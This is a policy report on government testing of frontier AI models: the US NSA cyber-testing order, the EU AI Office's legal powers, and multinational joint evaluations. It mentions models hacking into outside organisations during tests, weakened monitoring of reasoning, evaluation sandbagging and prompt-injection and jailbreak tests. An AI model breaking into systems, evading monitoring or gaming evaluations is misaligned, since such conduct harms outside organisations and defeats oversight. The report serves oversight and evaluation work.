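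Others see an advantage in being closer to the president, because the centre could gain prominence and perhaps more money. Its results had little effect on the June decision about Anthropic's models, and officials who hear from the testers regularly might pay more attention next time. The White House also prepares the budget request, though Congress has to approve the money.

The closer relationship with the White House may change less than either side expects. The centre was already open to political pressure when it formally answered only to the Commerce Department. Months before anyone described the new arrangement, the White House removed the centre's director, Burns, and the administration stopped its reports. More contact could bring the centre influence, but these have been the clearest results of White House attention so far.

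Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre out of NIST, or out of the Commerce Department altogether, because the department's main job is to promote economic growth. One alternative is the Department of Energy, which has experience with national security and large computers. The House bill calls for a study of moving the centre elsewhere within Commerce or making it a separate agency there. Transformer reports that putting the centre's duties into law would make it harder for an unfriendly administration to abolish it. The centre would still need a director, a larger budget and permission to publish.

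## The American order that moved cyber testing into classified hands

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before the news that CAISSI had to stop publishing its reviews. The order gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the final say on which AI models are unusually capable at hacking. The NSA is the intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks and protects the government's secret ones. Its tests of AI models are classified, and developers take part voluntarily.

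The order gives testers up to 30 days with a model, far longer than the four days AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the NSA has secure places to work. But the tests cover only hacking, a developer can decline to take part, and almost nobody outside the process can judge whether the method is sound.

### From the benchmark to the release

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to set up the process. It has four steps:

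1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
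4. The developer then releases it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The public release comes later.

The public may wait longer than a month because of the third step. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though some press reports count them back from the public release.

The partners get the model early so that they can find and fix flaws in important systems before criminals can use the same model to attack them. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get such help. It also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

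An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). By AISI's timings, 30 days is enough for automated tests and some red teaming, but a study of how much the model helps human hackers would probably need some of the 60 days that were cut.

Under the order, nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. But Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that the NSA applies the label using a benchmark that the developer can neither see nor contest. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order attaches no penalty to the label, but a company that refused access to a model the NSA had just called dangerous would be taking a risk, because the government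 has other ways to restrict it.

### What is left to CAISSI

Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a May report in The Washington Post that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department had disagreed over who should test models. The order settled the dispute in the NSA's favour for tests of hacking ability. The agencies must consult Commerce, through the director of NIST, when they design the benchmark and the rules for developers. The order does not name Commerce as an adviser on the NSA director's decision, and it does not mention CAISI.

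*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlights this choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body. There are good arguments for the choice. The NSA knows from its own work what a serious attack looks like, and it has cleared staff and protected computers, while CAISI has a small budget and no permanent director. However, the NSA also uses software flaws for spying, so unlike a civilian tester, it has an interest in keeping some of them secret.

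CAISI keeps its voluntary agreements with five developers, its work on biology and chemistry, and its assessments of Chinese models. It can still test American models for hacking ability, so two agencies may ask for the same model in the same month. Developers could reasonably object to doing the work twice, though two independent results would be more reliable than one.

### How the government limited GPT-5.6

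The government began to influence releases well before the process was ready. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both models went off the market until Anthropic, working with the government, had strengthened their security.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, and OpenAI released the model widely the next day.

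The delay was therefore 13 days. Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing the partners. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence firm RANE, describes them as "vetted by the federal government". OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. It also said it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default.

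GPT-5.6 is an imperfect example of how the order works, because the agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the rules. The government limited the release without any published finding that the model had passed a threshold. This suggests the process may matter less than the government's willingness to make requests.

Think tanks on both the left and the right have called the result a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made that argument on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer. It accepts that the controls may have been legitimate, but objects that the president can decide in secret who may release a model and who gets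 it early, and could use that power to reward friends or punish critics. It recommends that Congress set public rules and let developers challenge restrictions in court.

The order's wording supports the administration's claim that the process is voluntary, but the events of June support critics of that claim. The administration would have good evidence if a developer turned down a request, released its model on schedule and suffered no consequences. OpenAI's compliance is weak evidence either way, because the company may have wanted good relations with the government or feared the treatment Anthropic had received.

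### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the rules for developers, which the order calls a voluntary framework, were ready by the deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review the framework (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The White House decided to show the text only to participating companies.

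Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. During the 30 days, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed logs. The storage rules are sensible because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns, keeping sensitive details of many models in one place would attract thieves.

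Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is also unclear who can be a trusted partner and whether foreign governments qualify. This uncertainty predated the September request to keep new models from AISI. If a list of eligible partners had been published, the British government might have known in August whether it qualified.

The NSA wants more than the leaked definition covers. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

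In early September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the text on 10 September. It remained unreleased on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what was still unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with other governments.

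### What the tests leave out

The order requires no tests for biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control, and its benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". The leaked definition refers to national security risks in general, so officials could ask about biology while they have access to a model. But a model that was poor at hacking would not reach the order's threshold, even if it was very good at designing pathogens.

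Loss of control partly overlaps with hacking because a model that escapes its operators may have to break into other computers. Hacking tests measure whether a model could do this but not whether it would try, which was the more troubling question after AISI's July incident.

Another large gap is that the framework does not apply to open-weight models. According to Axios, it states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The administration has a commercial reason for this exclusion. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wants American open models to become a leading choice worldwide, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Chinese developers already publish strong open models, so American companies could lose customers if their open models were delayed, and the delay would not keep cyber capabilities from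 criminals.

Still, early testing is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. If the NSA finds a problem in a closed model after release, the developer can add filters or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model has neither option, so it needs the warning before publication.

The earlier example of five developers and 600 test campaigns a year shows roughly how much testing the order could cover. If half of the 40 models count as state of the art, testing those 20 for hacking in all three configurations takes 60 campaigns, or 10% of the total. If one of the five developers declines to take part, the figure falls to 48, or 8%. Those may be some of the most urgent tests, but CAISI, the companies and other testers would still have most of the testing to do.

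Limited funding could reduce the coverage further. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in 2027. It adds that a review that is too short could miss risks.

### The September accord

The White House took up some of the missing risks on 29 September, this time through a promise by the companies. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) set out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

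- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They include cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into outside systems.
- A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
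- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

These layers are the only known means of monitoring the promise, and none involves a government agency. The terms Mascellino reports include no deadline, no duty to publish the audits and no penalty for a company that breaks the promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

If the company chooses and pays its own outside auditor, the auditor could lose its next contract by writing a critical report. The auditor also examines the company's controls rather than testing the model. It could correctly find that a company had followed its biological testing procedure even if the test was too easy to reveal a danger.

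The signatories disagree about how much they have achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text allows for later laws, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually give auditors something definite to check.

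| | Executive Order 14409 | CAISSI's agreements | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | NSA and other agencies | CAISSI, with other agencies | The company and an outside auditor |
| Risks | Hacking | Hacking, biology, chemistry | Hacking, biology, chemistry, unintended behaviour |
| Companies | Any developer of a covered model that agrees | Five developers | Six signatories |
| Who gets the results | Government; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Government and the developer; few public reports on American models | The company's board |

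### Reasons for secrecy

Attackers could use a public benchmark to work out which methods the government can and cannot detect, as Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* explains. The NSA may also want to build tests from flaws that nobody else knows about, and publishing those would put real systems at risk. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to fail them.

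These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but they hardly apply to the framework. Publishing a rule on who qualifies as a trusted partner, or on how long a review lasts, would not show anyone how to break into a computer. The order classifies the benchmarking process but neither requires nor forbids publication of the framework. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision to withhold it "baffling".

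Secrecy also favours large companies. Companies that attended the August meetings can prepare for a review, while a smaller competitor cannot tell whether its next model might need one. According to Stan, developers of open models were largely left out of the preview. This is less urgent for them because the definition excludes open models, but they have no guarantee that it will stay the same.

The greatest drawback of a secret benchmark is that outsiders cannot find its mistakes. One possible mistake is setting the computing limit too low. If AISI had stopped each Zero Energy run at $168 and set a threshold of 50%, only the newer Astra model might have passed, although both models could do the task. AISI published enough for readers to notice this problem. If the NSA made the same mistake, a dangerous model could fail to receive the label, and few people would know.

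### Research centres as a second check

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the agency has the authority to catch an error. If the threshold were wrong, decisions based on it would be wrong too, and the person best placed to notice would be the director, who had approved it.

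The order's text only partly supports this objection. Three agencies develop the benchmark together and must consult several others, so the director does not set the standard alone. But the director makes the final determination, and most of the offices that advise on it also helped design the process, so they are unlikely to judge it as critically as a newcomer would.

Liu wants the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Universities and non-profits run these centres for the government under long-term contracts. She suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They have experience in AI and cybersecurity, and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The government would still make the final decision,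 as it does when it approves cloud services that outside assessors have checked.

The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, because they already work for the Defense Department and have relationships with the agencies that built the benchmark. A centre that regularly contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract. It could still catch technical mistakes, since an agency has less reason to resent having those corrected than having its policy criticised, but it would be a weaker check on political pressure.

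Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers both manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The time could be harder to find than she suggests. If an assessor took two weeks of the 30 days, the NSA would have 16 days left for its own tests. If the two weeks were added to the 30 days, the review would last 44 days, almost as long as the six and a half weeks between releases at a busy developer. Both could test at the same time, but the developer would then have to trust two organisations with an unreleased model.

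Assessing 20 models a year for two weeks each would keep one team busy for 40 weeks. At the Institute for Progress's rate of about $454,000 per employee, a team of ten would cost around $4.5 million a year. That is a small sum for the Defense Department, but almost half of what Congress gives CAISSI.

A less demanding option would be for the centres to check the benchmark itself once or twice a year. They could run it on models that are already public, look for tasks that are broken or too easy, and see how much the scores change with more computing power. This would use none of the 30 days. These checks would miss mistakes in how a particular model was handled, so the NSA could reserve full outside assessments for models that score close to the threshold.

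Liu also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. A hospital network or a power company could then see whether it qualifies and object if the government turned it down. Publishing the criteria would take no time from testing and reveal no secrets, so the administration could do it even if it rejected outside assessors.

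## The European AI Office: a legal right to test

In the European Union, a developer that refuses to let the government test its AI model risks a large fine. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained this power on 2 August 2026 and exercises it through its AI Office. In the first four months, the Commission sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, but it does not appear to have evaluated any model under the new power.

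European law gives the AI Office a legal right to test models, while Britain and the United States rely on voluntary access. But the office's safety unit has only about 40 people, and the office is still working out what to expect of outside testers. Lawyers also dispute whether the law covers models that are still in testing.

### What the AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. It puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, as McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

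The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out its powers over these models in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*:

| Article | Power | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | The Commission needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
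| 93 | Request safety measures, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | The step is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine a developer | The developer broke the rules or refused a request, intentionally or negligently |

The AI Office must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, before it evaluates a model. It can then evaluate the model only if the developer's answers under Article 91 were not enough to judge whether the developer was following the law, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk in the EU. It can investigate a systemic risk without requesting documents first.

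A warning from the Commission's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. A simple majority of the panel can issue a warning, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel in June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing access, even if the model was harmless. It could appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

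The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change these powers. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). While the amendments were still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that this delay did not directly affect Articles 91 to 93.

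### How far the testers can get in

The European Commission's separate rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), describe what access can include. The Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the computers that run it. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's state during a test. Its testers may get every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

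The developer must also make sure that no technical limits seriously impede the evaluation. This partly addresses the worry that a reluctant company would hand over only the minimum the law requires. If filters blocked half the tasks in a hacking test, the Commission would have a strong argument for demanding a version of the model without them, whereas AISI has to negotiate for one.

The Commission can require a developer to switch off logs of the testers' activity, which stops the company from learning the test questions and training its next model on them. But logs also help people notice when a test goes wrong, so a Commission team testing without them will need good monitoring of its own to avoid a repeat of AISI's July incident.

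Testing on the developer's computers would spare the Commission from having to store a valuable model securely. But the developer's staff might see the test material, so tests that use secret knowledge about weapons would still need a secure site elsewhere.

The Commission can hire outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. Choosing from the panel is probably quickest, but most panel members are academics, according to the Commission, and may not have a team ready to run long agent tests.

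When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Excluding everyone with a recent contract would rule out some of the people who know the models best.

### From goodwill to formal requests

Until August the Commission also depended on developers' goodwill, and it did worse than Britain. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the EU sought access to Mythos for months, until June. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the company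 later offered ENISA access to the model.

OpenAI was more forthcoming and gave the Commission access to a new model, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said at the time that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the Commission's powers took effect.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

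The Commission then turned to the summer's hacking incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

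If the answers are also insufficient, the Office will have its first ground for an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission has already mentioned stronger measures. On 11 September, Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The Commission has reasons to be slow to use its formal powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use those powers if talks are not sufficient. Talks can also fix a problem faster than a legal dispute. If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding under Article 93.

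Relations with the United States are another possible reason. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Fining an AI company for refusing a test could provoke a similar reaction.

Critics want the Commission to act sooner. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risks, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, as saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Their case is strongest for evaluations, because the Commission can test a model without first proving that its developer broke the law, and a first evaluation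 would show how well the procedure works.

### Testing before release

The New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, reports that the hacking incidents happened during the companies' own tests and that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's powers. That argument would be weaker for a model that was already on sale when it was tested. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's flagship, Sol, was one of two models that broke into Hugging Face.

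The same dispute affects whether the AI Office can insist on testing an unreleased model. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and some of the rules support this reading. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the Office should hear about it early. In an urgent case, the Commission can also order a developer to keep a model off the market, but it first needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. That evidence may be hard to find if the Act does not yet apply to the model.

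Even if the Commission has the right to test early, the procedure could take too long. Suppose it gives a developer two weeks to answer an Article 91 request, spends two more weeks studying the answer and consulting the AI Board, and allows one week for the developer to set up access. Testing would then start after five weeks. By AISI's timings, even light testing takes one to two weeks, so the result would arrive after six or seven weeks. The busy developer in the earlier example releases its next model after about six and a half weeks.

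The Office could save at least the first two weeks by investigating a systemic risk directly. A willing developer can still give testers access much sooner, because none of these steps are needed. OpenAI gave AISI only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, but did so before the release. Britain's voluntary system can therefore lead to earlier testing when a company cooperates, while the European law is more useful when it does not.

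A late test can still lead to action. If the Commission found a serious danger in a closed model, it could ask the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model from the European market. Withdrawal would not work for an open-weight model. The threat of withdrawal also gives the Commission little leverage if a company does not offer the model in Europe, as was initially the case with Mythos 5.1. Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

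### What developers promise in the Code of Practice

Developers and the evaluators they hire will probably still do most testing before release. Companies can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments, to show that they are following the Act. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission can still evaluate their models.

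The Code makes outside evaluators a key part of assessing systemic risk, but involving them is useful only if they are competent and independent. In July 2026 the AI Office discussed a system for scoring them with experts from 19 organisations. The Office wants evaluators to know the risk area, have the skills to test for it and be free from the developer's financial, managerial or operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

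A public score would make it harder for a developer to hire a weak or friendly tester and present the result as independent. Financial independence will be hard to judge when the developer pays the evaluator, and the experts at the workshop asked for clearer criteria.

How much time and access outside testers should get is less settled. The AI Office plans a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which independent testers work inside a company for a long period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether such access should be continuous or for a fixed term, and whether it should include training data and models the company uses only internally. It also asks who should settle disputes and when a company may black out parts of a report.

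How much the testers can find will depend on these details. A tester who visits for four weeks a year could miss a model that the company trained and used between visits. Continuous access would avoid this, but it would take more staff and make it harder for testers to stay independent of the people they work beside, so the Office also asks whether individual testers should rotate.

### Who would do the work

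The AI Office had 145 staff in July, according to a Commission official quoted by Soares. The safety team had 38 people, and the regulation and compliance team had 34. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Those backgrounds should help with hacking tests, but studying biological risks requires different specialists.

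Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed adding 38 people to the Office, and that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil reported the expansion as under way. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The safety and compliance teams have 72 people in total. If all 38 new staff joined those two teams, they would have 110, still 50 short of the recommended minimum.

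Testing every model in the earlier example would mean running 12 to 23 light campaigns at once. If the whole safety team did nothing else, it could assign two or three people to each campaign. But the law lets the Office choose which models to evaluate, and Touzet recommends concentrating on the few developers with the most capable models.

Running several evaluations at once would still strain the team, because each could involve a legal dispute over access as well as technical work. The Office also has to study the answers from more than 30 companies. Outside experts can do some of the testing, but the Office's staff have to choose them and check their results. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work.

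### Whose standard a model has to meet

Even with enough staff and full access, the Office would have to decide what counts as safe. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers make many of these decisions and present them as technical matters. The Code calls for some justification but lets developers decide how much to explain.

She gives an example from OpenAI's tests of what GPT-6 Astra can do. When the model refused a task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done it. Suppose a model completes 30 dangerous tasks out of 100, refuses 50 and fails 20. It scores 80% under OpenAI's rule and 30% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's rule is more cautious, because it is more likely to exaggerate a danger than to miss it. But a reader who compares scores from companies that use different rules could draw the wrong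 conclusion about which model is more dangerous.

The Commission's testers could use their access to settle this question by asking for a version of the model that does not refuse and seeing how many of the 50 tasks it completes. Access would help less with another of Martino Lena's examples. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway because it considered the model's underlying alignment the main safeguard. Better measurements could show how much of the ability to monitor the reasoning had been lost, but someone would still have to decide how much loss is acceptable.

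Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's development where such judgements arise. Developers would have to say what they decided at each point and why, but they would not have to reach a particular answer. The Office could then compare companies and question those that made unusual choices. This would need far fewer people than testing every model, though some companies might respond with stock phrases. The Office could use an evaluation under Article 92 to check whether a company's explanation matched what its model did.

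## Joint tests by several countries' institutes

The AI Office belongs to an international network of ten institutes and government offices that have run joint tests since 2024. Sharing the work could help small teams, because institutes that each test the same model in English partly repeat one another's work.

So far, the joint tests have brought in languages and local knowledge that no single institute has, and they have exposed mistakes in method. They have not given smaller institutes early access to new models, so they have added little to pre-release testing.

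### The network and its exercises

The members launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, according to *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the mission statement on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED). They come from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. In December 2025 they gave the network its present name, which refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety, and made Britain its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

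The new name suits the joint tests, which are mainly meant to improve testing methods:

| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Languages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | One open | 14 in one of the tests | Three public benchmarks |
| Chat safeguards, February 2025 | All members except the US | Two open | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language |
| Agents: leaks and fraud, July 2025 | All members except the US | One closed, one open | 9 | 156 tasks per language |
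| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | UK, EU and Australia ran the tests | Two open | Not compared | 119 tasks, ten attempts each |
| Agents: leaks, January 2026 | South Korea, Singapore | One closed, two open | Not compared | 660 runs |

### One model, three scores

In the pilot, three institutes gave the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the same test of school mathematics. The American institute measured a score of 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The teams then shared their code, read each other's records and found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning.

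After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2% and its measured error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). More than 60% of the model's apparent errors therefore came from the test, which an institute working alone might never have noticed.

On a reading test, scores ranged from 73.3% in Britain to 82.7% in the United States. The gap this time came from different methods rather than a mistake. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions. Institutes that want comparable results therefore have to agree on how much effort to put into getting good answers from the model, as well as on the questions.

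### Safeguards in ten languages

The February 2025 exercise tested whether chat models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules.

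*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people judged, on average, 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English. The models were weakest against attempts to trick them. In Japan's own run, these attempts worked on one model 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English. But English was not always the safest language, since the models did worse on privacy in English than in several other languages.

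### Agents that leak, defraud and hack

The July 2025 exercise tested agents with tools such as email and databases, whereas earlier exercises had tested chat. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which were run in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The tools were simulated, so no agent could send a real phishing email.

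Each language had 156 tasks of three kinds. In 93, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed by refusing. In 38, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction that the agent had to ignore. The other 25 were ordinary jobs that needed care, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contained a password.

In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the larger, closed model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open one passed 14% to 35%. These rates are much lower than in the chat exercise, but they exaggerate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution.

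Britain led the hacking tests, which used two public benchmarks, Cybench with 40 tasks and Intercode with 79. The American centre did not take part, but it supplied the version of Cybench that the testers used. The testers changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the score. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, because both models stopped improving before 1 million.

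Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models. A year later, AISI found that it did not hold for Claude Mythos, which was still improving at 100 million tokens. Shared methods therefore need regular updates, or institutes will agree on a token limit that is too low.

Faults in the test environment also lowered scores. They appeared in 13% of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the agent was told to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The joint write-up still contains an error. According to its analysis, Model E got worse when its output was more random, but according to its summary, Model F did.

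### What translation does to a test

Canada's testers saw an agent fail to look up a customer by name in a task translated into Telugu. The translators had written the name in Telugu script, both in the request and in the simulated database. The agent understood the request but converted the name back into Latin letters before searching, so the database found no match.

The effect on the score depends on the kind of task. In an ordinary task, the agent fails even though it did nothing unsafe. If the search was part of a hidden malicious instruction, the agent may pass because the attack failed. In the Telugu leak tasks, 14% of the larger model's runs and 18% of the smaller model's ended in technical failures, compared with 1% and 12% in English.

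A model can also seem safer in a language because it is less capable in it. The smaller model passed 8 percentage points more of the leak tasks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that the model was worse at carrying out malicious instructions in Farsi, and expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A good safety score in a language the model handles poorly is therefore weak evidence that its successor will be safe in that language.

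Other differences between languages came from real failures of the safeguards. Kenya wrote a task in which the agent poses as a phone company and sends a customer a fake link for changing their mobile money PIN. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. South Korea compared 239 pairs of results in English and Korean. The agent passed only in English in 50 pairs and only in Korean in 9. If language made no difference, those two numbers should be about equal.

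Even a perfectly translated prompt can test the wrong thing, because laws differ between countries. One prompt in the chat exercise treated T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright. But the Cantonese reviewer judged answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright expired in 2016, so helping the user was legal.

Sometimes it is unclear which language a test has measured. One chat model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% of them in Mandarin.

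### Checking the automatic scorer against people

In the leak and fraud tests, two agents each did 156 tasks in nine languages, which produced about 2,800 records of what an agent had done. Reading them all takes people a long time, so the institutes wanted to know whether a language model could do the scoring. Two models read each record, including the agent's reasoning and use of tools, and marked it as a pass or a fail. People fluent in each language then marked the same records. Singapore left the models' marks off the human reviewers' main marking sheets, because reviewers in the chat exercise had been able to see such marks.

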